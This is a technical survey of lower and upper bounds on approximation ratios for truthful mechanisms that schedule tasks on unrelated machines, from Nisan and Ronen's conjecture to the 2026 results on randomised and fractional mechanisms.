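Koutsoupias and Vidali, in *A lower bound of 1 + φ for truthful scheduling mechanisms*, extended this to $n$ machines with $n - 1$ open tasks, where machine $i$ needs $a^{i+j-2}$ hours for task $j$. Either the first machine gets every open task, or some input has a ratio of at least $1 + a$. If the first machine gets them all, lengthening its private task to $a^{n-1}$ gives a ratio of

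$$1 + \frac1a + \frac1{a^2} + \dots + \frac1{a^{n-1}}.$$

For large $n$ the two bounds are equal when $a$ is the golden ratio $\varphi \approx 1.618$, and both are about 2.618. With eight machines the bound is 2.601. The 2.618 bound remained the best for more than a decade. In 2020 other researchers raised it to 2.755, and Dobzinski and Shaulker raised it to 3. After these results, the best ratio for a hundred machines could still have been anywhere from 3 to 100.

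### Mechanisms that treat machines alike

Ashlagi, Dobzinski and Lavi (2012) gave the first strong evidence for the conjecture in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Anonymous Scheduling Mechanisms*. They proved the bound of $n$ for *anonymous* mechanisms, under which two machines that swap their times also swap their tasks.

Their hard input has $n$ tasks, with all times between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$. The machines are ordered so that each is slightly faster than the next at every task. An anonymous truthful mechanism with a finite ratio must give all the tasks to the fastest machine, as VCG does.

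The proof is by induction on the number of tasks, and the case of one task and two machines shows how anonymity matters. Suppose A needs 1 hour, B needs 2, and B gets the task. By weak monotonicity, B still gets the task if its time falls to 1.3 or 1.6, and A still doesn't get it if A's own time then rises. So B gets the task when A needs 1.6 hours and B needs 1.3, and also when A needs 1.3 and B needs 1.6. These inputs differ only by a swap, so an anonymous rule would have to give the task to A in one of them. With more tasks, a machine can trade one task for another, and the induction becomes much longer.

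Ashlagi and colleagues concluded that any mechanism that refuted the conjecture would have to be strange. They noted that treating bidders unequally is known to help in digital-goods auctions, but doubted that the same method would work for scheduling, where a machine has a private number for each task rather than the single one a bidder has.

### Tasks that only two machines can do

Even when one machine's allocation is fixed, the mechanism can still reassign the remaining tasks among the other machines. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2020) avoids this difficulty by making every task extremely slow on all but two machines. If one of these two does not get the task, a mechanism with a reasonable ratio must give it to the other. This gave a lower bound of $\sqrt{n-1}$, the first that grows with the number of machines. For a hundred machines, it raised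 the bound from 3 to about 10. A later version of the paper improved the bound to $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$.

In 2023 Christodoulou and colleagues used inputs of the same kind to prove the full bound of $n$. Every pair of machines shares a huge number of tasks that only these two can do. Each task initially takes zero time on one of its two machines, so the optimal makespan starts at 0, and tasks that the adversary leaves unchanged add nothing to the optimum later.

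When all other times are fixed, weak monotonicity implies that machine $i$ gets a task it shares with machine $j$ if $i$'s time is below some threshold and loses it if $i$'s time is above. The threshold $\psi_{ij}(z)$ depends on $j$'s time $z$. Under VCG the threshold is $z$. A mechanism that favours machine $i$ might use $2z$, in which case $j$'s threshold $\psi_{ji}(z)$ is $z/2$ when $i$'s time is $z$.

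The adversary looks for a *star*, which consists of a machine called the root and one task that it shares with each of the other $n - 1$ machines, the leaves. The root needs no time for these tasks, and each leaf needs $z$ for its own. Suppose the star has two properties:

1. The root's $n-1$ thresholds add up to at least $(n-1)z$.
2. The root keeps all $n-1$ tasks when its times for them rise to just below the thresholds.

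The root then works for about $(n-1)z$ or more, while the leaves could have done one task each in time $z$, so the ratio is at least about $n-1$. If the adversary also lengthens the root's private task from 0 to $z$, the root has another $z$ of work, but the optimum is still $z$ because the leaves can do all the shared tasks, so the ratio approaches $n$.

### Why the thresholds cannot all be low

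A mechanism cannot avoid the first property by setting all thresholds low, because a low threshold for one machine means a high one for the other. In a unit square with machine $i$'s time for a shared task on one axis and machine $j$'s on the other, either $i$ or $j$ gets the task at almost every point. The area where $i$ gets it is at most $\int_0^1 \psi_{ij}(z)\,dz$, and the area where $j$ gets it is at most $\int_0^1 \psi_{ji}(z)\,dz$. The square has area 1, so the two integrals add up to at least 1.

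The integrals over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of machines add up to at least $n(n-1)/2$. If every machine's thresholds added up to less than $(n-1)z$ for every $z$, then each machine's integrals would total less than $\int_0^1 (n-1)z\,dz = (n-1)/2$. The total over all $n$ machines would then be less than $n(n-1)/2$, a contradiction. So for at least one machine and one time $z$, the thresholds add up to at least $(n-1)z$, which is the first property.

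This argument assumes that each pair of machines has one threshold function, but the threshold for a task could depend on the times for the other tasks that the pair shares. To exclude this, Christodoulou and colleagues fix the times for all tasks except two that the same pair shares. This leaves a truthful mechanism for two machines and two tasks, and an earlier theorem of theirs lists all such mechanisms. Apart from degenerate cases and odd behaviour at isolated points, there are two types. A *task-independent* mechanism allocates each task using only the times for that task. An *affine minimiser* gives each machine a weight and each possible allocation a fixed surcharge, and picks the allocation with the smallest weighted total time plus surcharge.

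Surcharges that tie the two tasks together lead to an infinite ratio. Suppose the mechanism adds a surcharge $c$ whenever the tasks go to different machines. Let A need time 0 for task 1 and $c/2$ for task 2, and let B need $c/2$ for task 1 and 0 for task 2. Splitting the tasks takes no time but incurs the surcharge $c$, while giving both to one machine takes only $c/2$, so the mechanism gives both to one machine. The makespan is then $c/2$, although the optimum is 0. A mechanism with a finite ratio must therefore treat the two tasks independently, at least when the other tasks contribute nothing to the optimum.

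The adversary draws the times at random and includes enough tasks for each pair that many of them have almost identical threshold functions. This produces a root that shares many interchangeable tasks with each leaf. Whichever task the adversary picks for each leaf, the resulting star has the first property.

### The Box Theorem

The second property does not follow from the first, because a threshold describes what happens when only one of the root's times rises. Suppose there are two leaves, both thresholds are 1, and the root keeps both tasks only while its times add up to at most 1.5. The root keeps both tasks if one time rises to 0.99 and the other stays at 0, but it loses both if both times rise to 0.99. On a graph of the root's two times, the region in which it keeps both tasks is a square with one corner cut off diagonally.

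Christodoulou and colleagues call a star a *box* if this region includes its outer corner, apart from a tiny margin. Their *Box Theorem* states that if the root shares enough tasks with each leaf, then some choice of one task per leaf is a box. They prove it by induction on the number of leaves, starting with one leaf, where there is no corner to cut off.

With two leaves, they show that two tasks per leaf are enough. The first leaf has tasks 1 and 1′, and the second has tasks 2 and 2′. At least one of the four ways to pick one task per leaf is a box. The theorem about two machines and two tasks applies to tasks 2 and 2′, but not directly to tasks 1 and 2, which involve three machines.

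Suppose all four pairs have a corner cut off, and fix the root's time for task 1 at a value where the cuts apply. Then the mechanism cannot allocate tasks 2 and 2′ independently. If it did, making task 2′ very slow for the root would not move the boundary between tasks 1 and 2, so the root would still keep task 1 when its time for task 2 is zero. But the cut for tasks 1 and 2′ implies that the root loses task 1. The mechanism must therefore act as an affine minimiser on tasks 2 and 2′, and its thresholds change linearly with the leaf's time.

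As a result, when the second leaf becomes faster at task 2, the diagonal cut moves parallel to itself and does not disappear. The adversary moves the cut until it meets the axis, while the second leaf's time is still positive. The adversary then shrinks the first leaf's time for task 1 to 0, which by the same argument pushes the cut towards the origin. The root then loses both tasks although they take it almost no time, and the second leaf has to spend a fixed positive time on task 2, so the ratio is unbounded.

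So no group of four pairs can consist entirely of failures. If each leaf has $\ell$ tasks, the pairs form an $\ell \times \ell$ grid in which no four failures are the corners of a rectangle. A theorem from graph theory then limits the number of failures to $2\ell\sqrt\ell$. The share of pairs that are not boxes is therefore at most $2/\sqrt\ell$, or 2% with 10,000 tasks per leaf.

For three or more leaves, assume that almost all smaller stars are boxes. Most stars then have the property that leaving out any one leaf gives a box. The region for such a star is either a box or a box with a single corner cut off. If the corner is missing, replace the task of one leaf with another task of the same leaf, and look at how the mechanism treats the old and the new task together:

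- If it treats them independently, the star with the new task is a box.
- If it acts as an affine minimiser, the thresholds are linear. Making the leaf faster moves the cut until it reaches a face of the box. That face belongs to a smaller star, which would then have a missing corner too. But the proof uses stars whose smaller stars remain boxes throughout such changes, so this case is impossible except for a small share of the choices.

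Each additional leaf can multiply the share of failures by a large factor that does not depend on $\ell$. Since the share starts at no more than $2/\sqrt\ell$, it is still below 1 after $n - 1$ leaves if $\ell$ is large enough. Therefore, at least one box with all the leaves has both properties.

### Computing time and the number of tasks

The proof uses only weak monotonicity, so no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can achieve a ratio below $n$, even with unlimited computing time. If the machines' times were public, a computer with unlimited time could find the optimal schedule, and a fast algorithm by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos would come within a factor of 2. VCG also needs little computation, since it only has to find the fastest machine for each task. Anastasiadis and colleagues showed in 2026 that lotteries over allocations can reduce the ratio to about $n/2$.

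The bound of $n$ applies to mechanisms that must handle any number of tasks. With fewer tasks than machines, VCG has a ratio below $n$. The Box Theorem as stated requires more than $10^{23}$ tasks per leaf even for three machines. The 2020 proof of the $\sqrt{n-1}$ bound also uses exponentially many tasks. The paper leaves open whether that many are necessary, but notes that at least on the order of $n^{3/2}$ are, because with fewer tasks some truthful mechanisms have a ratio below $\sqrt{n-1}$.

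If every time is one of two publicly known values, "low" or "high", a deterministic mechanism by Lavi and Swamy has a ratio of 2 for any number of machines, and no truthful mechanism has a ratio below 1.1. In their paper on universally truthful mechanisms, Anastasiadis and colleagues cite a deterministic mechanism by Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan that uses a prediction of all the times. Its ratio is constant if the prediction is accurate and on the order of $n$ if it is not.

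Nisan and Ronen showed that the obstacle disappears if the mechanism can measure how long each task actually took before it pays anyone. The mechanism computes the best schedule for the reported times, then pays each owner the time its machine actually spent minus the makespan, calculated from that machine's actual times and the other machines' reported ones. The first part of the payment cancels the cost of the work, so each owner is left with minus the makespan and, like the designer, wants to minimise it. Each owner therefore does best by reporting honestly and running at full speed, and the schedule is optimal, although finding it can take exponential time.

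## Scheduling unrelated machines: the randomised bound of (n+1)/2

The bound of $n$ applies only to deterministic mechanisms. With two machines it equals 2, and Nisan and Ronen's original paper improves on this with a universally truthful randomised mechanism that has a ratio of 7/4.

### A lottery for two machines

The mechanism tosses a fair coin for each task to pick a favoured machine. The favoured machine gets the task unless its reported time is more than 4/3 times the other machine's. If A is the favoured machine and gets the task, its owner receives 4/3 of the time B reported. If B gets the task instead, its owner receives 3/4 of the time A reported. Whatever the result of the coin tosses, each task is allocated by a second-price auction with a handicap. No owner's report affects that owner's own price, so reporting the true time is always best.

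Suppose there are two tasks with these times in hours:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 4 |
| Machine B | 4 | 3 |

The best schedule takes 3 hours. For each task, neither machine takes more than 4/3 as long as the other, so the task goes to whichever machine its coin favours. The four equally likely results have makespans of 3 hours (each machine does its faster task), 4 hours (each does its slower task), and 7 hours in the two cases where one machine does both. The average is 21/4 hours, which is 7/4 times the best.

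VCG would find the best schedule here. But when the machines tie on two 1-hour tasks, its schedule can take 2 hours where 1 is possible, while the lottery's schedule takes 1.5 hours on average.

The handicap of 4/3 is a compromise between two types of bad input. Suppose A needs 4 hours for task 1 and 100 for task 2, and B needs just under 3 hours for task 1 and 4 for task 2. B gets both tasks however the coins land and works for almost 7 hours, but giving task 1 to A would reduce the makespan to 4. A larger handicap would let A win task 1 some of the time, but would also cause more bad assignments on inputs like the one in the table. With a handicap of $\beta$, the worst ratios on these two types of input are $1 + 1/\beta$ and $\frac34(1+\beta)$, which are equal at $\beta = 4/3$. Mu'alem (2026), in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling*, notes that Nisan and Ronen credit Daniel Lehmann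 with the case analysis that proves 7/4 for all inputs.

Later lotteries for two machines lowered the ratio, first to 1.6737 in Lu and Yu's *An Improved Randomized Truthful Mechanism for Scheduling Unrelated Machines* (2008) and then to 1.586 in work by Chen, Du and Zuluaga, which is still the best known for universally truthful mechanisms on two machines. For $n$ machines, Mu'alem and Schapira designed a universally truthful lottery with a ratio of $7n/8$, which Lu and Yu lowered to about $0.837n$. Each of these ratios is that of a two-machine lottery multiplied by $n/2$.

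### A lower bound that stayed below 2

All of these ratios grow in proportion to $n$, but the best lower bound for randomised mechanisms, $2 - 1/n$, stays below 2. With 100 machines, the best ratio for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation could have been anywhere from 1.99 to 52.5, so randomisation might have removed almost all of the loss.

The method behind $2 - 1/n$ cannot give a bound that grows with $n$, because its hard inputs contain one contested task, and putting that task on the wrong machine only doubles the makespan. Such a bound needs inputs on which one machine ends up with many tasks at once, as in the deterministic proof.

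In September 2026, Anastasiadis and colleagues adapted that proof to universally truthful mechanisms. They showed that a lottery over a finite or infinite list of deterministic truthful rules has a ratio of at least

$$\left(\tfrac32 - \sqrt2\right)(n-1) \approx 0.086\,(n-1).$$

The constant is small, so this bound improves on $2 - 1/n$ only for 24 or more machines. But it proved that a universally truthful lottery can reduce the deterministic ratio by at most a constant factor.

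By Yao's principle, it was enough to find a random input on which every deterministic truthful rule does badly on average. The adversary builds it in three steps:

1. As in the deterministic proof, every pair of machines shares many tasks that only these two can do. Each of these tasks takes one machine of the pair no time and the other about 1 hour. Chance decides which machine is the fast one, and each machine is fast for exactly half of the pair's tasks.
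2. The adversary draws one machine at random as the root. For each of the other machines, the leaves, it draws one shared task that takes the root no time. These $n-1$ tasks form the star.
3. The root's time for each star task rises from 0 to $c$ hours, where $c$ is about 0.29.

If every leaf did its own star task, all machines would finish in about an hour, because every other task takes no time on some machine. But a truthful rule assigns many star tasks to the root.

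To see why, suppose that both machines of a pair needed about an hour for their shared task. The mechanism would give the task to one of them. Since the adversary chose the root and the fast machine at random, the root would on average get half of its star tasks under these conditions. Call these its strong tasks. By the Box Theorem, the root of almost every star would keep all $n-1$ tasks even if its times for all the strong ones rose to nearly an hour at once, while the others still took it no time.

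Now suppose the root keeps only $k$ star tasks when each takes it $c$ hours. Let $P$ be the payment its owner forgoes by doing these $k$ tasks instead of all $n-1$. When the strong tasks take nearly an hour each, the owner does better with all the tasks, so $P$ is at least the time that giving up the others would save. On average this is at least $\frac{n-1}{2} - k$ hours. When every task takes $c$ hours, the owner does better with only $k$ tasks, so $P$ is at most the time saved, which is $c(n-1-k)$. Therefore

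$$\frac{n-1}{2} - k \le c\,(n-1-k), \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \ge \frac{\frac12 - c}{1-c}\,(n-1).$$

With 101 machines and $c = 0.29$, the root keeps at least 29.6 of its 100 star tasks on average and runs for about 8.6 hours, although all the machines could finish in about 1 hour.

These inputs depend on $K$, a common cap on the ratios of the rules in the lottery. The proof obtains this cap by first cutting the lottery down to finitely many rules. To keep a shared task away from the other $n-2$ machines, the adversary sets their times for it to $K^2$ hours. The cap also guarantees that the root's threshold for a task is at least $1/K$ of the leaf's time. Without the cap, the root might lose tasks that take it almost no time. The number of shared tasks also has to grow with $K$ for nearly all stars to be boxes. With three machines, $K = 5$ and a margin of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives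 about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ tasks per pair to limit the exceptions to 1%.

### From lotteries to shares

With ten machines, the September bound gives only 0.77, which is weaker than the trivial bound of 1. In November 2026, a paper on tight bounds by Anastasiadis and colleagues, another by Wang and colleagues, and Li's *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* all raised the bound to $(n+1)/2$ and extended it to all mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. The first two groups report that generative AI helped with their proofs.

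Since Yao's principle does not help with truthfulness in expectation, Anastasiadis et al. and Wang et al. replace the lottery with a fractional mechanism. If the lottery gives machine A a task with probability 0.3, the fractional mechanism gives A 30% of the task, and it pays each owner the lottery's expected payment. An owner's cost is the sum of the costs of the separate tasks, so each report gives the owner the same utility as the lottery does in expectation, and the fractional mechanism is truthful.

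This step can lower the makespan but cannot raise it. Suppose two tasks each take 1 hour on either of two machines, and a separate coin toss assigns each task. Half of the time one machine gets both, so the expected makespan is 1.5 hours. If each machine does half of each task, both finish after 1 hour. In general, each machine's load in the fractional mechanism is its expected load in the lottery, and the largest of these expected loads is at most the lottery's expected makespan. A lower bound for fractional mechanisms therefore also holds for lotteries.

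This works only if the proof compares the fractional mechanism with the best schedule that does not split tasks, because that is the benchmark for a lottery. If a single task takes 1 hour on either of two machines, the best schedule finishes in 1 hour without splitting the task and in half an hour with splitting. Both proofs use the benchmark without splitting.

The bound is easy to prove for mechanisms that allocate each task using only the times for that task. Consider a task that only two machines can do and that takes either of them 1 hour. Their shares add up to 1. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of machines, so if every pair has such a task, the shares of all $n$ machines add up to $n(n-1)/2$. At least one machine has shares that total $(n-1)/2$ or more. Make this machine the root, keep only the $n-1$ tasks it shares with the others, and add a 1-hour task that only the root can do. The root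 works for at least

$$\frac{n-1}{2} + 1 = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

hours. If each leaf did its shared task, everybody would finish in 1 hour.

With three machines, the shares for the three pairs add up to 3, so some machine has a total of at least 1. Including its own task, that machine works for at least 2 hours, so the ratio is at least 2.

The last step assumed that the root's share of each task stays the same when the other pairs' tasks disappear and its own task appears. A general mechanism could cut the root's share of each task when the root has work to do on many tasks. The two papers rule this out in different ways.

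### Padding, Laplace transforms and the star

Anastasiadis and colleagues use an input in which every pair of machines shares $\ell$ interchangeable tasks and each machine also has one task of its own. They recover enough independence between the tasks in three steps.

The first is padding. They add many extra tasks, each of which takes some machine no time, and average the mechanism over all ways to relabel the tasks and over the number of extra tasks of each type, which varies from $K$ to $2K$. Here $K$ is any large number and not a cap on ratios. Averaging preserves truthfulness and the approximation ratio. As $K$ grows, the averaged mechanism acquires two properties:

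- A task that takes exactly one machine no time goes entirely to that machine. If another machine received a share of the task, it would receive the same share of each of the $K$ identical copies, and its load would grow without limit as $K$ grows.
- A change in the times of a task does not affect the other tasks, provided the task still takes some machine no time. The change has the same effect as replacing one extra task with another of a different type. Since the mechanism averages over many possible numbers of extra tasks, one more or one fewer barely matters. The shares change by at most $4/(K+1)$, which is 0.4% for $K = 999$.

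The next step is to show that two tasks shared by the same two machines, A and B, have independent effects. A machine's *disutility* is the amount by which its honest owner's utility falls when the machine's times rise from zero to their actual values. Disutility grows with the time for a task at a rate equal to the machine's share of that task. For example, if A has 40% of a task and its time for that task rises by a minute, its disutility rises by 0.4 minutes.

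Let $a_1, a_2$ be A's times for the two tasks and $b_1, b_2$ B's. Let $U$ be A's disutility from both tasks minus the sum of its disutilities from each task when the other takes both machines no time. Define $W$ in the same way for B. If the two tasks have independent effects, $U$ and $W$ are zero everywhere. Padding already implies that $U = 0$ if $a_1$ or $a_2$ is 0, and that $W = 0$ if $b_1$ or $b_2$ is 0. The machines' shares of each task add up to 1 whether or not the other task takes any time, so every change in A's share is offset by an opposite change in B's:

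$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial a_h} = -\frac{\partial W}{\partial b_h} \qquad \text{for } h = 1, 2.$$

Multiply both sides by $e^{-\alpha_1 a_1 - \alpha_2 a_2 - \gamma_1 b_1 - \gamma_2 b_2}$, for any positive numbers $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \gamma_1, \gamma_2$, and integrate over all possible times. This is a Laplace transform. Integration by parts turns the derivative with respect to $a_h$ into a multiplication by $\alpha_h$ and the derivative with respect to $b_h$ into a multiplication by $\gamma_h$. The boundary terms vanish because $U$ and $W$ are zero where the corresponding times are zero. If $\hat U$ and $\hat W$ are the transforms of $U$ and $W$, then

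$$\alpha_1 \hat U = -\gamma_1 \hat W \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_2 \hat U = -\gamma_2 \hat W.$$

For $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = \gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 2$, these equations become $\hat U = -\hat W$ and $\hat U = -2\hat W$, so both transforms are 0. They are also 0 for almost all other choices of the four numbers, and by continuity for the rest. A function whose Laplace transform is always 0 is itself 0, except at exceptional points. This short calculation replaces the list of all truthful mechanisms for two machines and two tasks that the deterministic proof relied on.

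The result covers only tasks that the root shares with the same leaf. Tasks shared with different leaves may still affect each other, but the last step shows that this hardly matters for a star. Suppose each leaf takes 1 hour for every task it shares with the root. The root's times start at zero, and then its time for one task per leaf rises to $v$. The $\ell$ tasks shared with a leaf are interchangeable and have independent effects, so raising the root's time for one of them to $v$ has exactly $1/\ell$ of the effect of raising it for all of them. The root's disutility therefore equals its expected disutility when, independently for each leaf, its times for all $\ell$ tasks rise to $v$ with probability $1/\ell$ and otherwise stay at zero.

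If $\ell$ is large, the experiment rarely raises the tasks of more than one leaf, so interactions between leaves have little weight. To make this precise, compare $v = 1$ with a slightly smaller value $u$. Let $N$ be the sum of the root's shares of the star tasks at time $u$, and let $q_j$ be the root's share of a task it has in common with leaf $j$ when only that task takes the root 1 hour.

- As the times rise from $u$ to 1, the root's disutility for the star grows by at most $(1-u)N$.
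- In the experiment, disutility never falls when $v$ rises. If only leaf $j$'s tasks rise, which happens with probability $\frac1\ell\left(1-\frac1\ell\right)^{n-2}$, it grows by at least $\ell(1-u)\,q_j$.

Dividing by $1-u$ gives

$$N \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac1\ell\right)^{n-2} \sum_j q_j.$$

By the earlier count of shares, there is a root whose $q_j$ sum to at least $(n-1)/2$. With ten machines and $\ell = 1{,}000$, the factor multiplying this sum is 0.992, so the root keeps at least 4.46 of its nine star tasks.

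Finally, the root's time for its own task rises from 0 to 1 hour, and its times for the star tasks fall very slightly. By weak monotonicity, its total share of the star cannot fall. The root then works for about 5.46 hours, while the optimum is about 1 hour, and a larger $\ell$ brings the ratio as close to 5.5 as desired. The full proof uses leaf times slightly longer than 1 hour, because independence may fail at isolated values.

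### Counting interactions between tasks

Wang and colleagues directly measure how much the tasks affect each other. Suppose A gets 50% of task 1 when task 1 is the only task and 40% when task 2 is added. The second-order interaction is the difference, −10 percentage points. Adding task 3 may change the effect of task 2, and that change is the third-order interaction. Higher orders are defined in the same way. A mechanism that treats every task separately has only first-order interactions.

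They prove that any truthful fractional mechanism with a finite ratio has a replacement with almost the same ratio and no interactions among $n$ or more tasks. The proof again adds tasks that take some machine no time, then uses Laplace transforms. For any group of tasks, the transforms satisfy one equation per task, with one unknown per machine. If the group has at least as many tasks as machines, the only solution is zero. With two machines and two tasks, these are the two equations for $\hat U$ and $\hat W$.

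The rest of the proof does not use truthfulness. It uses a star with a centre and $n-1$ leaves. The centre shares a batch of $L$ tasks with each leaf and has another batch of $L$ tasks of its own, and each task takes $1/L$ hours. The adversary assigns the machines to the positions in the star at random and then includes each task with probability $\rho$.

If $\rho$ is so small that there is hardly ever more than one task, the mechanism sees a single task and two machines that can do it, each equally likely to be the centre. The centre therefore does half of the task on average, or all of it if the task is its own. Its expected load is about

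$$\frac{n-1}{2}\,\rho + \rho = \frac{n+1}{2}\,\rho.$$

A single task takes $1/L$ hours on any machine, so the optimal schedule has no advantage yet. For larger $\rho$, each batch contains about $\rho L$ tasks, and the optimal schedule gives one batch to each machine, so every machine finishes after about $\rho$ hours. The adversary can ensure this even for tiny $\rho$ by choosing a large $L$.

To keep up, the mechanism would have to shift work away from the centre as quickly as $\rho$ increases, which requires high-order interactions. A given group of $k$ tasks is present with probability $\rho^k$, and only groups of fewer than $n$ tasks matter, so the centre's expected load is a polynomial in $\rho$ of degree at most $n-1$. The load divided by $\rho$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-2$ that stays between 0 and $n$, and such a polynomial can fall only at a limited rate, whatever $L$ is.

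With three machines, this polynomial is a straight line. It equals 2 at $\rho = 0$ and is never negative for $\rho$ up to 1, so at $\rho = 0.01$ it is at least 1.98. If $L$ is 100 million, the best schedule takes at most $1.003\,\rho$ hours on average, and the ratio is at least 1.97.

### Mechanisms that match the bound

For fractional mechanisms, the best possible ratio is exactly $(n+1)/2$. Anastasiadis and colleagues credit Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács with finding a mechanism that achieves it years earlier. The mechanism divides each task in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is a machine's time for the task. If machine A needs 1 hour for a task and machine B needs 2, A does four fifths and B one fifth. A machine's share falls as its reported time rises, and the mechanism handles each task separately, so there are payments that make it truthful.

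To bound a machine's load, compare the mechanism with the best schedule. Machine $i$ spends at most the optimal makespan on the tasks it has in the best schedule. Consider a task that the best schedule gives to another machine $s$. Machine $i$'s time on its share of this task is at most

$$\frac{1/t_i^2}{1/t_i^2 + 1/t_s^2}\; t_i \;=\; \frac{t_i\,t_s}{t_i^2 + t_s^2}\; t_s \;\le\; \frac{t_s}{2},$$

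because $t_i^2 + t_s^2 \ge 2\,t_i t_s$. So machine $i$ spends at most half of the optimal makespan on the tasks of each of the other $n-1$ machines, for a total of at most $1 + \frac{n-1}{2} = \frac{n+1}{2}$ times the optimum.

A lottery can use the same numbers as probabilities, but then chance can overload a machine. How much this increases the makespan depends on how the lottery links the draws for different tasks. If two tasks each take 1 hour on either of two machines, separate coin tosses give an average makespan of 1.5 hours. A single toss that gives task 1 to one machine and task 2 to the other always gives a makespan of 1 hour. Each machine gets each task with probability 1/2 in both cases, so a mechanism that is truthful in expectation may link the draws in whichever way gives the lowest expected makespan.

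In 2008, Lu and Yu gave a mechanism of this type with a ratio of $(n+5)/2$. Li removed the remaining gap for more than seven machines with a mechanism that achieves $(n+1)/2$ and runs in expected polynomial time. The best ratio is also known for three machines, where it is 2. For four, five and six machines, Li's mechanisms have ratios of 3, 3.28 and 3.63, compared with lower bounds of 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

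Li shows that, with two machines, the best ratio for randomised mechanisms that are truthful in expectation is about 1.505996, slightly above the fractional ratio of 1.5. Mu'alem cites an earlier mechanism by Kuryatnikova and Vera whose ratio is within a millionth of this value for inputs with only two tasks.

A universally truthful lottery has less freedom to link the draws, because the allocation has to satisfy weak monotonicity for every result. The one that Anastasiadis and colleagues published in September 2026 treats each task separately:

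1. Find the fastest reported time for the task, and exclude every machine that needs more than twice as long.
2. Draw a random weight $E_i$ for each remaining machine from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Give the task to the machine with the smallest $E_i \cdot t_i^2$. If some machines need no time at all, pick one of them at random instead.

Suppose A needs 1 hour, B needs 1.5 and C needs 3, so C is excluded. If the weights are 1.62 for A and 0.5 for B, the scores are 1.62 and $0.5 \cdot 1.5^2 = 1.125$, so B gets the task. B would still have won with any time up to 1.8 hours, since $0.5 \cdot 1.8^2 = 1.62$, and its owner is paid 1.8. For fixed weights, a machine that wins a task still wins if it reports a shorter time, so the mechanism is truthful whatever the weights are. Because the weights are drawn from an exponential distribution, each remaining machine wins with probability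 proportional to $1/t^2$. Here A wins with probability 9/13 and B with probability 4/13.

Each machine's expected load is therefore still at most $(n+1)/2$ times the optimum, and the exclusion in the first step limits how far the actual load can stray from it. No task adds more than twice its fastest time to any machine, and the fastest times of all tasks add up to at most $n$ times the optimum. The probability that a machine exceeds the bound on its expected load by more than $q$ times the optimum is then at most $e^{-q^2/(2n)}$. This leads to a ratio of at most

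$$\frac{n+1}{2} + 2\sqrt{n \ln n} + 2.$$

For large $n$ the first term dominates, so the ratio is asymptotic to $n/2$. For small $n$ the guarantee is worse than VCG's: with ten machines it is about 17, while VCG guarantees 10. It improves on $0.837n$ only for more than about 200 machines.

The table shows what the autumn 2026 results changed. A single number is the exact best ratio, and a range means that the best ratio lies within it.

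| | 2 machines | 3 machines | 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Universally truthful, before | 1.5 to 1.586 | 1.67 to 2.51 | 1.9 to 8.37 |
| Universally truthful, now | 1.506 to 1.586 | 2 to 2.51 | 5.5 to 8.37 |
| Truthful in expectation, before | 1.5 to 1.586 | 1.67 to 2.51 | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| Truthful in expectation, now | 1.506 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Fractional, before | 1.5 | 1.67 to 2 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
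| Fractional, now | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

With many machines, randomisation reduces the best deterministic ratio by about half, and no randomised mechanism can do better, even with unlimited computing time. Like the deterministic lower bound, this one applies to mechanisms that must handle any number of tasks.

### Universal truthfulness against truthfulness in expectation

For large $n$, the best ratios of the two kinds of randomised mechanism differ only in lower-order terms. This need not hold when the times are restricted. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Auletta, Christodoulou and Penna that separates the two kinds when each machine's private information is a single bit.

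A small example shows how this can happen. There are two machines and three tasks. Each machine is either normal or slow, only its owner knows which, and everybody knows the times for both cases:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal machine | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow machine | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If both machines are normal, the best schedules take 2 hours, with one machine doing tasks 1 and 2 and the other doing task 3. If only A is slow, the single best schedule gives task 1 to A and the other two to B, for a makespan of 3 hours.

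When A goes from normal to slow, its times on tasks 1, 2 and 3 rise by 2, 3 and 1.5 hours. Weak monotonicity requires the total rise on the tasks A has afterwards to be no more than the total rise on the tasks it had before. Afterwards A has task 1, with a rise of 2. The condition holds if A had tasks 1 and 2 before, with a total rise of 5, but fails if it had task 3, with a rise of 1.5. So a deterministic truthful rule that is optimal on both inputs must give A tasks 1 and 2 when both machines are normal. By the same argument with the machines swapped, it must give tasks 1 and 2 to B, so no deterministic truthful rule can be optimal on every input.

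A mechanism that is truthful in expectation can solve the problem by flipping a fair coin to decide which machine gets tasks 1 and 2. A's average total before the change is $(5 + 1.5)/2 = 3.25$, which is more than 2. If both machines are slow, one should do task 2 and the other tasks 1 and 3, and weak monotonicity holds whichever machine gets task 2. The mechanism is therefore optimal on all four inputs.

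By Yao's principle, every universally truthful lottery has a ratio of at least 15/14. Suppose the adversary draws the input with two normal machines with probability 1/7 and each of the two inputs with exactly one slow machine with probability 3/7. A deterministic truthful rule that is not optimal on the first input takes at least 3 hours there instead of 2, and one that is optimal there takes at least 3.5 hours instead of 3 on one of the other two. In both cases the rule's average ratio is at least $1 + \frac{1}{14}$.

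Mu'alem also cites Lavi and Swamy's method for the setting in which every processing time is either low or high. The method turns any algorithm with an approximation ratio of $c$ into a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a ratio of $3c$.

### When the designer knows how the times are distributed

A designer who knows the distribution of the processing times can require only that honest reporting be best for each machine on average over the other machines' times. The known lower bounds under this weaker requirement are much smaller, and Mu'alem raised the best one from 1.2 to 4/3 in September 2026. The new bound also applies to randomised mechanisms, and it holds even with two machines and two tasks.

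In a simplified version of the example, A needs either 1 hour for task 1 and 0.01 hours for task 2, or 0.99 hours for task 1 and 2 hours for task 2, with equal probability. B always needs 2 hours for task 1 and at least 200 for task 2. In the first case A should do both tasks, which takes 1.01 hours. In the second case B should do task 1 while A does task 2, which takes 2 hours. The average is 1.505 hours.

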